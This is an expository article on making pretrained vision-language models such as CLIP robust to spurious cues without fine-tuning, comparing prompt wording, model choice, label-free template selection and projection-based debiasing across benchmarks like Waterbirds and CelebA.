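# Making a pretrained model robust without fine-tuning: zero-shot correction, a few labels, or retraining

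## The problem and what each remedy needs to know

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a large, general dataset so that other people can apply it to their own tasks. Some of these models work on a new task with no further training. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A user supplies a photograph and a list of possible descriptions, and CLIP scores how well each description fits. Models of this kind are often accurate on average but still fail on predictable kinds of input, because they rely on cues that usually accompany a thing but aren't part of it, such as the water around a duck.

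Someone who wants to use such a model anyway can try to correct it without labelled examples, can collect a few to guide the correction, or can fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights change. These options differ in the resources they need and, less obviously, in how much a person has to know beforehand about the task and the model's likely mistakes.

### Classifying without training

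Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a many-dimensional space shared by both encoders. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lower it between that image and the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

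To make a classifier out of this, the user writes one short text, a prompt, for each class: "a photo of a landbird", "a photo of a waterbird". The text encoder embeds the prompts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the class with the highest cosine similarity wins. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write the rule as follows, up to small changes of notation, with $\phi_I$ for the image encoder, $\phi_T$ for the text encoder and $t_c$ for the prompt of class $c$:

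$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

For probabilities instead of a bare winner, one divides each similarity by a constant $\tau$, the temperature, and normalises:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_c))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature changes how confident the output looks but not which class scores highest. A model used in this way is a zero-shot classifier. Radford and colleagues point out that it is also an ordinary linear classifier that uses each prompt's embedding as the weights for its class, whereas a conventional classifier has to learn those weights from labelled pictures. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

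### How the background gets into the score

The image embedding covers the whole picture, so the formula does not separate the bird from the lake behind it. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, split the CLIP score into parts due to the object, the background, and the two together, plus a remainder. The background part remains when the object is missing, so a picture of empty scenery can score well for a class it does not contain. They trace this to the training objective, which links an object and a scene more strongly the more their co-occurrence exceeds chance.

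*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses a small calculation to show how the error arises. Suppose one axis of the embedding space runs from land to water and another from waterbird to landbird. A picture of a landbird over water has a component of 0.7 towards water and 0.3 towards landbird. The waterbird prompt has 0.4 towards water and 0.6 towards waterbird, and the landbird prompt has 0.4 towards land and 0.6 towards landbird. Multiplying the matching components and adding the results gives the waterbird prompt a score of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 and the landbird prompt a score of −0.10. The classifier therefore predicts "waterbird", even though the picture's embedding has a component towards landbird. The background components of the picture and the prompts both contribute to the mistake. If the prompts had no background component, the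 picture would score 0.18 for landbird and −0.18 for waterbird, and the classifier would be right.

Those numbers are invented, but measurements on real embeddings look similar. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures of cars against city and country backgrounds. Two pictures with the same class of car and the same kind of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584, so the background affected similarity nearly as much as the class did.

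### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious attribute is a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that goes with a class in some data without defining it. Most researchers study spurious attributes with the Waterbirds benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The class and background together define four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so even the rare combinations have enough pictures to measure a model's performance on them.

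Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

Peng and colleagues report zero-shot CLIP's accuracy for each group in Waterbirds. It correctly classified 88.5% of landbirds on land and 94.4% of waterbirds on water, but only 59.0% of waterbirds on land and 34.6% of landbirds on water. The last figure is the worst-group accuracy. The worst group is not the rarest one in the Waterbirds training set, and there is no reason to expect it to be, because a zero-shot model never trains on that set and learned its associations from web data.

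Average accuracy, unlike worst-group accuracy, depends on how the groups are weighted. Peng and colleagues give 64.9%, the plain average over the test pictures. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, which would bring the average of the same four accuracies to about 87%. This makes Waterbirds averages from different papers hard to compare. For ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP models, Adila and colleagues report an average of 88.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 27.3%.

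### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of over 200,000 celebrity portraits, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *SegDebias* (2025), a paper on correcting CLIP during use. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. The rarest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. CLIP has a milder problem on this dataset. Adila and colleagues measured ViT-L/14's accuracy at 80.6% on average and 74.3% in the worst group.

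UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made each picture by pasting a car and an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a city or country background. The task is to tell city cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Background and object each match the class in 95% of the training pictures, and the combinations of class, background and object make eight groups. Both attributes conflict with the class in only 0.25% of the training pictures, about ten per class. The worst group is usually one where both conflict, so worst-group accuracy does not show which attribute caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate accuracy gap for each.

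In PACS and VLCS, the style of a picture or the collection it came from takes the place of the spurious attribute. PACS contains pictures of seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles, which are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. VLCS contains five classes drawn from four existing photo collections. In tests by Adila and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 98.1% accuracy on PACS, with 79.8% in the worst group, and 72.6% on VLCS, with 4.2% in the worst group. The smallest groups they list have 80 pictures for PACS and 20 for VLCS, and in a group of 20 a single picture changes the accuracy by five points.

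### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. A remedy that works for one kind of shift may not help with another.

Waterbirds represents the case where group proportions change. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training models for such shifts, describes the data in use as the same groups mixed in different, unknown proportions. Worst-group accuracy is then a lower bound on overall accuracy, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by the new proportions. This guarantee holds only if the groups cover everything that varies and the data within each group has the same distribution as in the test.

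Changed class frequencies are a separate matter, though the two often come together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat an input as a set of core features that define the class plus an attribute $a$, and factor the probability of class $y$ into three terms:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

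A spurious correlation distorts the middle term. If water is much more common behind waterbirds than behind birds in general, a water background raises the probability of "waterbird". Class frequencies enter only through the last term. Yang and colleagues find both spurious correlation and class imbalance in Waterbirds and in CelebA, so a gain on either benchmark does not by itself show which problem a method has fixed.

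In a new domain, the data at deployment have attribute values that the training data lacked, such as sketches when a model was trained only on photographs. The PACS and VLCS datasets come from research on this problem. If a model was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, those images probably included some sketches, so the four PACS styles are not clearly new domains for it and in practice work much like four more groups.

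The remaining kind is deliberately altered inputs. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and added a similar watermark to every validation picture. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 lost only 4.4 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, which suggests that it had learned the same cue from web data. A fixed watermark is a milder test than an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to each picture.

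Most of the evidence on correcting models without fine-tuning concerns a narrow kind of change in group proportions. Mertia and colleagues note that researchers have tested methods for frozen models, whose own weights stay unchanged, almost exclusively on benchmarks with a single spurious attribute.

### Why avoid fine-tuning, and what the alternatives use

Fine-tuning needs labels, which cost money. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for the interest in alternatives. Another reason it gives is that fine-tuned models lose accuracy when the data shift again. Fine-tuning also has a computing cost, which Peng and colleagues say limits how widely people can apply such methods.

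Fine-tuning also risks making the model less useful in general. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on pictures with weak spurious cues against the accuracy predicted from pictures with strong ones. CLIP did markedly worse on this comparison after gaining a single linear layer trained on ImageNet, even though its image encoder had not changed. Some users also have no access to the weights they would need to tune. The text models that Adila and colleagues corrected included OpenAI's Ada, which customers could use only through an interface that returned embeddings.

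Fine-tuning does not automatically fix the problem either. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

The table lists what each remedy may use, roughly from least to most. RoboShot, in the first row, is Adila and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to guess which cues are misleading.

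| Information | What someone has to supply | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | The list of classes | Rewording prompts; corrections based on a language model's guesses, as in RoboShot |
| A named spurious attribute | The knowledge that, say, the background misleads the model | Removing that attribute from the embeddings |
| Unlabelled images | Pictures from the task, collected beforehand or arriving in use | Adjusting the model or its scores to those pictures |
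| Class labels for measuring or choosing | A small validation set: labelled pictures kept back from any fitting | Checking whether a correction helps; choosing between versions |
| Group labels | The spurious attribute as well as the class of each labelled picture | Measuring worst-group accuracy; giving rare groups more weight |
| Labels for training a small layer | A labelled training set | A linear probe, which is a linear classifier on frozen embeddings |
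| Labels for fine-tuning | A labelled training set, the weights and the computing power | Changing the model itself |

The order is only approximate. Naming the background takes a minute for someone who already suspects it but may be impossible for someone who does not, and a hundred group labels can take less work to collect than ten thousand class labels. The first two rows also overlap. RoboShot's user supplies only the task description, but the method still acts on an attribute, which a language model names. Mertia and colleagues call this "a change of oracle", because the method cannot detect when the language model has named the wrong thing. Unlabelled images can also become available in different ways, and Dong and colleagues distinguish a large stock available in advance, a single batch at test time, and a stream that arrives piece by piece.

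Papers in this field advertise methods as working "without fine-tuning", "without training" or "without labels", which mean different things. A method without fine-tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed, one without training fits no parameters, and one without labels doesn't require anyone to annotate examples from the task. A linear probe avoids fine-tuning but uses both training and labels. Picking the best of ten prompts on fifty labelled pictures uses labels but no training. Some forms of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use from the unlabelled inputs that arrive, update the model's weights without any labels. The names of methods can be misleading. In "label-free adaptation", an extension of RoboShot, Adila and colleagues use no labels to train a matrix that transforms the embeddings, but they use a labelled validation set of as few as 100 pictures to choose which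 version of the matrix to keep.

Every accuracy figure in this literature comes from a labelled test set, which a user with only class names does not have. Such a user can apply a correction that worked on Waterbirds but cannot directly check whether it works on their own data. For each row of the table, the questions are therefore how far the extra information raises worst-group accuracy, how it changes average accuracy, and whether anyone without labels could tell a gain from a loss.

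## Trying another model or another prompt first

The easiest remedies are to replace CLIP with another public model of the same type or to reword the prompts. A user can do either in an afternoon without changing the embedding method. Either step can change worst-group accuracy more than many published corrections do, but without labels it is hard to tell whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

### Another model

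In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published the widest comparison, testing 194 public models as zero-shot classifiers on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The models span 16 families and 24 training datasets, and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The study reports a Spearman correlation for each design choice, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

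Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where two misleading cues act at once. The amount of training data correlated more consistently with the three measures, at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. ImageNet accuracy, which people usually use to choose models, had a correlation of only 0.27 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. One model from Google's SigLIP family scored 83.1% on ImageNet and 86.4% in the worst UrbanCars group, while a large MetaCLIP 2 model scored 83.0% and 31.2%.

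Large models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. Size was a poor guide on UrbanCars, where the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one. The average loss there comes from the nine comparisons within SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, which average a loss of about 15 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5.

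Results for separate groups of pictures suggest why. On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for pictures where the background and object both match the car, but 0.16 where both conflict with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

They also report a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between a curated training set, DFNDR-2B (78.7%), and an unfiltered one of similar size, CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%). They attribute the whole gap to curation, which is too strong a claim because the averages cover different model designs and the makers of DFNDR-2B did more than filter the data. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B are a closer comparison, since DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the same kind of web data as CommonPool-1B. Accuracy was much higher with the filtered set on ImageNet (77.3% against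 54.0%) and in the worst CelebA group (81.1% against 52.7%), but it was 62.0% with both sets on UrbanCars.

Switching still looks worthwhile for someone using OpenAI's original CLIP. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model that reads a picture in patches 32 pixels wide, reached 75.8% in the worst CelebA group and 29.6% in the worst UrbanCars group. A SigLIP2 model of the same size class, with 16-pixel patches, reached 87.2% and 83.2%. It is one of only six models in the top 20 on both benchmarks. But rankings change with the task. The MobileCLIP2 family came first on UrbanCars and seventh on CelebA, so a model that scores well on a public benchmark is worth trying but may not do well on a different task.

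### Another wording

*Cross-Modality Debiasing* (Pang, Hoang and Zhou, 2024) tested several prompt wordings for using CLIP to classify people in CelebA portraits as blond or not blond. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for the four wordings it tested on all three CLIP models. The blank in each wording stands for "blond" in one prompt and "not blond" in the other.

| Prompt | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
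|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of …" | 49.2% | 35.6% | 28.8% |
| "photo of a … people" | 52.9% | 49.2% | 77.9% |
| "photo of a … hair people" | 65.2% | 61.1% | 70.7% |
| "a photo of a … hair people" | 62.6% | 70.6% | 64.5% |

On ViT-L/14, changing only the prompt's wording moved the result by 49 points. Dropping the first "a" from "a photo of a …" raised it from 39.7% to 65.2%. The best wording for one model can be a bad one for another, as the second row shows. Average accuracy doesn't identify the safest prompt either. In the last two rows, both on ViT-B/32, "photo of a … hair people" had the higher average, 86.4% against 85.2%, but was 9.5 points worse in the worst group.

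Some of these gains probably have little to do with gender, the spurious attribute in this task. With the prompt "a photo of …", ViT-L/14 had an average accuracy of 39.1%. Most people in the test pictures are not blond, so an average that low means the model labelled more than half of the non-blond people as blond. "A photo of not blond" is odd English, and a clearer phrase can raise accuracy by fixing the wording as well as by reducing any reliance on gender. Comparing results for men and women with the same hair colour would help separate these two effects, which worst-group accuracy cannot do.

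Class names can also bring the cue into the prompt. For example, "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the two backgrounds. To avoid this with UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues used vehicle types such as "sedan" and "pickup" instead of "urban car" and "country car".

### Naming the background in the prompt

A user who already suspects the background can mention it in the prompts, which are then called group prompts. Waterbirds then has four prompts instead of two, such as "waterbird with water background" and "landbird with water background", and the model's answer is the class in the best-scoring prompt. A picture of a lake should match both "water" prompts equally well, so the choice between them should depend on the bird.

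Adila and colleagues tested this on two CLIP models, as well as ALIGN (a similar model from Google) and AltCLIP (a version of CLIP with a different text encoder). The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Model | Waterbirds, class only | Waterbirds, background named | CelebA, class only | CelebA, gender named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 43.5% | 72.7% | 74.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
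| ALIGN | 50.3% | 5.8% | 77.2% | 67.4% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 29.4% | 79.7% | 79.0% |

Only ViT-B/32 gained. ALIGN's average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.0% to 72.5%, which would have hidden its collapse there. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, 2026) found harm outside the standard benchmarks too. On chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, group prompts lowered the worst-group accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, from 44.8% to 27.6%. They point to earlier work in which CLIP gave too much weight to the largest object in a picture and the first words of a prompt. If so, the extra words do not cancel out as neatly as the idea requires.

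Papers disagree about whether group prompts help CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report a rise from 35.4% to 49.8%, while Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, report a fall from 54.2% to 46.4%. The scores with group prompts are close, and most of the disagreement is in the starting scores.

### Why the starting points differ

The same problem affects ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, one of the most common test cases. The weights and test images are public, yet published figures for the uncorrected model's worst-group accuracy range from under 28% to over 56%. The table includes a paper by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, whose method is discussed below.

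| Source | Waterbird prompt | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | "an image of waterbird" | 27.5% | 80.4% |
| Adila and colleagues | the same, according to Ye and colleagues | 27.9% | 80.7% |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | of the form "a photo of a …" | 41.4% | 68.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | "a photo of a waterbird" | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | "a photo of a waterbird." | 47.0% | 88.8% |
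| Pang and colleagues | "a waterbird" | 56.8% | 74.8% |

Differences in prompts account for most of the spread in worst-group results. Papers that used "an image of" agree to within half a point, and papers that used "a photo of a" fall between 41% and 47%. The spread among the "a photo of a" papers could come from small differences, such as whether the prompt ends with a full stop or how the images were prepared, but the papers don't establish the cause. The papers probably also weight the groups differently in their averages. Zhu and colleagues report an "in-distribution" average, which would explain why their average differs from Pang and colleagues' by 19 points when their worst-group results are nearly the same.

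The size of a reported gain therefore depends heavily on the prompt used as the baseline. Adila and colleagues report 54.4% for RoboShot, their correction based on a language model's guesses. That is 26.5 points above their own baseline, but only 13 above that of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues and 7 above that of Zhu and colleagues. It is slightly below what Pang and colleagues got from the prompt "a waterbird" with no correction. Group prompts lose a larger share of their gain. Adila and colleagues and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues both measured 43.5% with them, which is 15.6 points above the first group's baseline but only 2.1 above the second's, which was 41.4%.

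These subtractions are a little unfair to the corrections, which might also do better with a better prompt. Pang and colleagues could identify "a waterbird" as the best wording only because they had a labelled test set. A fair test would run the model with and without a correction on the same prompts, and include a few sensible rewordings among the baselines. Results would still vary somewhat between laboratories. Ye and colleagues measured RoboShot at 39.3% on this model, 15 points below its inventors' figure.

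### SAGE: letting the scores choose the prompt

Ye and colleagues proposed SAGE in November 2025 as a way to choose a prompt without labels or any knowledge of the spurious attribute. It starts from 80 standard templates, such as "a bright photo of a …" and "a sculpture of a …". For each picture $x$ and each template $T_j$, it fills in every class name $c$, computes the usual cosine similarities, and takes the difference between the highest and the lowest:

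$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_{c}\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(T_j(c))\big)-\min_{c}\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(T_j(c))\big)$$

This difference is the separation score. SAGE then classifies the picture with whichever template has the highest score, so different pictures can use different templates. It can also average the similarities over several of the highest-scoring templates, but using a single template usually worked best.

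Across five models, average worst-group accuracy rose from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds, from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA, from 75.5% to 81.9% on PACS and from 23.0% to 33.8% on VLCS. Average accuracy rose on the first three and barely changed on VLCS. But the Waterbirds baseline was a weak prompt, "an image of", and when Ye and colleagues picked a template at random, it reached 40.1%, so the separation score accounts for about 5 of the 8 points gained. On CelebA a random template did no better than the baseline, so the whole gain seems to come from the score. Averaging all 80 templates, a common way to make CLIP more accurate, reached 36.2% on Waterbirds and 73.2% on CelebA, slightly below the original prompts on both.

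The results also vary by model. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 reached 41.3% with SAGE, 45.8% with a random template and 48.4% with all 80 templates. ALIGN fell from 50.0% with the original prompt to 47.0% with SAGE.

The reasoning behind SAGE is that a prompt tainted by a spurious cue pulls the scores of the right and the wrong class together, so wide separation indicates a clean prompt. This doesn't follow, because a cue can also push the wrong class far ahead. The toy calculation from Adila and colleagues, with a landbird over water, makes this easy to check. There the original prompts gave the wrong answer with a separation of 0.20, and prompts without a background component gave the right one with a separation of 0.36. So far SAGE would choose well. Now suppose that a third template gives prompts with 0.8 of background and only 0.2 of bird. The waterbird prompt scores 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2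 = 0.50 and the landbird prompt −0.50. The separation is 1.00, the widest of the three, and SAGE would choose the template that relies most on the water. (Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, as cosine similarity does, leaves the order unchanged.)

The paper's own theorem also supports this. For an image whose background belongs to the wrong class, the theorem gives the right class a probability near zero and the wrong class wins, so the two probabilities are far apart. But the argument for SAGE assumes that the same kind of bias makes them nearly equal.

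The remaining support for SAGE is empirical. Ye and colleagues found that templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on all five models, but they report this test only for CelebA. They also found that one template scored highest for the great majority of pictures in each dataset. With two classes, this is probably because the separation score depends on the distance between the two prompts' embeddings as well as on the picture, so a template that places "waterbird" and "landbird" far apart has an advantage on every picture. SAGE may therefore mostly find one template that makes the classes distinct. That is often useful, but it does not show that the template distinguishes the classes by features of the birds.

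### Finding out what the model relies on

Several of these steps would be easier if the spurious attribute were known. One option is to ask a language model to guess it. Another is to look for it in the pretrained model's mistakes, which requires class labels on some pictures but no group labels.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen classifier. For each class, the method cuts patches from the pictures the classifier assigned to that class. It then breaks the network's internal activations on those patches into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One concept might respond to feathers and another to waves.

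The next step uses the classifier's errors. For a misclassified picture with activations $a$ and true class $y$, the method computes how the activations would have to change to reduce the error $L$, and moves them one step in that direction while leaving the weights alone:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L(h(a),y)$$

Here $h$ is the last part of the network, which turns activations into class scores, and $d$ is the size of the step. The method then checks which concepts the step switched on or off. If the classifier missed a waterbird because there was no water in the picture, the step tends to add the water concept. If it mistook a landbird for a waterbird because of a lake, the step tends to remove it. Real features of the bird should show this pattern less strongly. The score for concept $k$ in class $y$ is the average of two rates:

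$$S_{y,k}=\tfrac12\big(E^{y,k}_{\mathrm{FN}}+E^{y,k}_{\mathrm{FP}}\big)$$

$E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the net share of false negatives in which the step switches the concept on, and $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the net share of false positives in which it switches the concept off. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of bias.

On a network trained on Waterbirds, the flagged concepts showed vegetation for landbirds and waves and sea for waterbirds. Removing them from the activations at inference raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. The gain on CelebA was smaller, from 43.4% to 53.8%. The flagged concepts there correlated only weakly with gender (0.16, against 0.12 for the other concepts) and seemed to respond to the length and shape of hair. Because the method works on small patches, it finds only pieces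 of gender, which shows across the whole face.

The method needs the true class of every picture it learns from, although the paper's subtitle calls it "label-free". It also needs plenty of errors. If nearly every waterbird in the labelled pictures is on water, the classifier may make too few mistakes to reveal the cue, so Vitry and colleagues suggest stress tests or data from a different setting. They tested ordinary image networks trained on the biased data, not zero-shot CLIP. The method also requires non-negative activations, so it can't be applied directly to CLIP's final embeddings.

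Zhu and colleagues look for the affected pictures instead of the cue. They remove the directions of the class prompts from each CLIP image embedding, train a small classifier on what is left, and flag the pictures it gets wrong. With most of the class information gone, the classifier has to rely on things like the background, so its errors should be the pictures where the background misleads. On the Waterbirds training set, this caught 80.4% of the worst group, and 44.3% of the flagged pictures belonged to that group. Flagging the errors of an ordinarily trained classifier caught almost as many (78.6%), but only 24.1% of the flagged pictures were from the worst group. Neither method explains the errors, so someone still has to work out what the flagged pictures have in common.

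A model may not rely on a cue that other models use, so each model has to be checked directly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that models trained like CLIP had not learned CelebA's link between gender and hair colour, although networks trained on CelebA itself commonly do. Before a cue is removed, a person also has to judge whether it is spurious, because that depends on the task and no method can decide it from the data alone. Reeds behind a bird, for example, are a distraction when naming the bird but useful evidence for naming its habitat.

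## Removing a spurious direction from the embeddings

Someone who knows or suspects which cue misleads a model can try to subtract it from the embeddings. If $v$ is a spurious direction, meaning a direction in embedding space along which the cue varies, the corrected version of an embedding $x$ is

$$x'=x-\frac{\langle x,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. The fraction measures how far $x$ extends along $v$. Subtracting that much of $v$ from $x$, an operation called projection, removes the component along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Embeddings that differ only along $v$ become identical, just as two towns on the same north–south line share a position when places are described by longitude alone.

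To remove several directions at once, one makes them the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiplies each embedding by

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

One can apply $P_0$ to the pictures, the prompts or both. Because $\langle P_0x,c\rangle=\langle x,P_0c\rangle$, removing the background from a prompt $c$ has the same effect on the inner product as removing it from the picture $x$. With cosine similarity, the choice can affect the rankings only through the lengths of the prompts.

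The hard part is finding $v$, because the axes of a real embedding space aren't labeled with concepts such as "water". Published methods differ mainly in how they find such directions and how much they remove along them.

### Describing the cue in words

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used CLIP's text encoder to find the spurious directions. They embedded short descriptions of the cue, such as "a photo of a male", and compared them with the class prompts. On Waterbirds, each class prompt was more similar to the description of its matching background, even before any image was involved. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land description and 0.66 with the water description, while the waterbird prompt had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

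Their simplest correction puts the descriptions into $A$ and applies $P_0$ to the class prompts, leaving the pictures alone. Researchers had earlier used the same technique to remove gender from word embeddings. But a phrase like "water background" is only a rough guide to the way CLIP represents water, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that name the same class with different cues, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After a good correction, the two embeddings of each pair should nearly coincide, so little should remain of the difference between them. If $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are these differences for the $n$ pairs, the corrected matrix $P$ minimises

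$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\|Pd_m\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The solution needs no training:

$$P^{*}=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}d_m d_m^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The new factor shrinks directions instead of deleting them. For a single pair whose embeddings differ by $d$, it divides the component along $d$ by $1+\lambda\|d\|^2$. At $\lambda=1000$, the value used in the experiments, about 1% of that component would remain if $\|d\|^2$ were 0.1.

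The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Projection only | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% (77.3%) | 48.1% (83.6%) | 74.0% (78.7%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% (82.3%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the calibrated version raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. Projection alone was much less reliable. In the second row, it raised average accuracy by 4 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, so checking only the average would have hidden the harm.

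Chuang and colleagues chose $\lambda=1000$ because worst-group accuracy rose with $\lambda$, which a user without labels could not have observed. The choice mattered little, though, since $\lambda=200$ already gave 71.8% with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Starting from $P_0$ mattered more on that benchmark. Calibration alone worked well on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. Chuang and colleagues attribute this difference to gender being easier to describe in a prompt than a background.

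### Asking a language model for the directions

With the method of Chuang and colleagues, the user has to name the cue. RoboShot hands that job to a language model and applies the correction to the image embeddings. It works as follows:

1. Ask the language model to "list the biased/spurious differences" between the classes, and then to list the true visual differences. For Waterbirds, the answers might include the pair "water background" and "land background" for the spurious differences, and "long beak" and "short beak" for the true ones.
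2. Embed both phrases of each pair with the text encoder, subtract one from the other and rescale the result to length 1. Whatever the two phrases share cancels out.
3. Replace the harmful directions with a set at right angles to one another that covers the same space. Do the same with the helpful directions.
4. Remove the picture's component along each harmful direction, rescaling the embedding to length 1 after each removal.
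5. For each helpful direction $u$, add the picture's component along $u$ a second time, which doubles it.
6. Compare the result with the class prompts in the usual way.

Adila and colleagues work through the procedure on their example of a landbird over water, which the uncorrected classifier calls a waterbird. They deliberately use imperfect guesses. The harmful direction has 0.9 of water and 0.1 of landbird, and the helpful one has 0.1 of water and 0.9 of landbird. The picture's inner product with the harmful direction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the direction's inner product with itself is 0.82, so the method subtracts 0.66/0.82 ≈ 0.805 times the direction. Ignoring the rescaling, the embedding and the scores change like this:

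| Stage | Water | Landbird | Score, waterbird prompt | Score, landbird prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After removal | −0.0244 | 0.2195 | −0.1415 | 0.1415 |
| After amplification | −0.0006 | 0.4337 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Removal alone corrects the answer, although it also takes away about a quarter of the landbird component.

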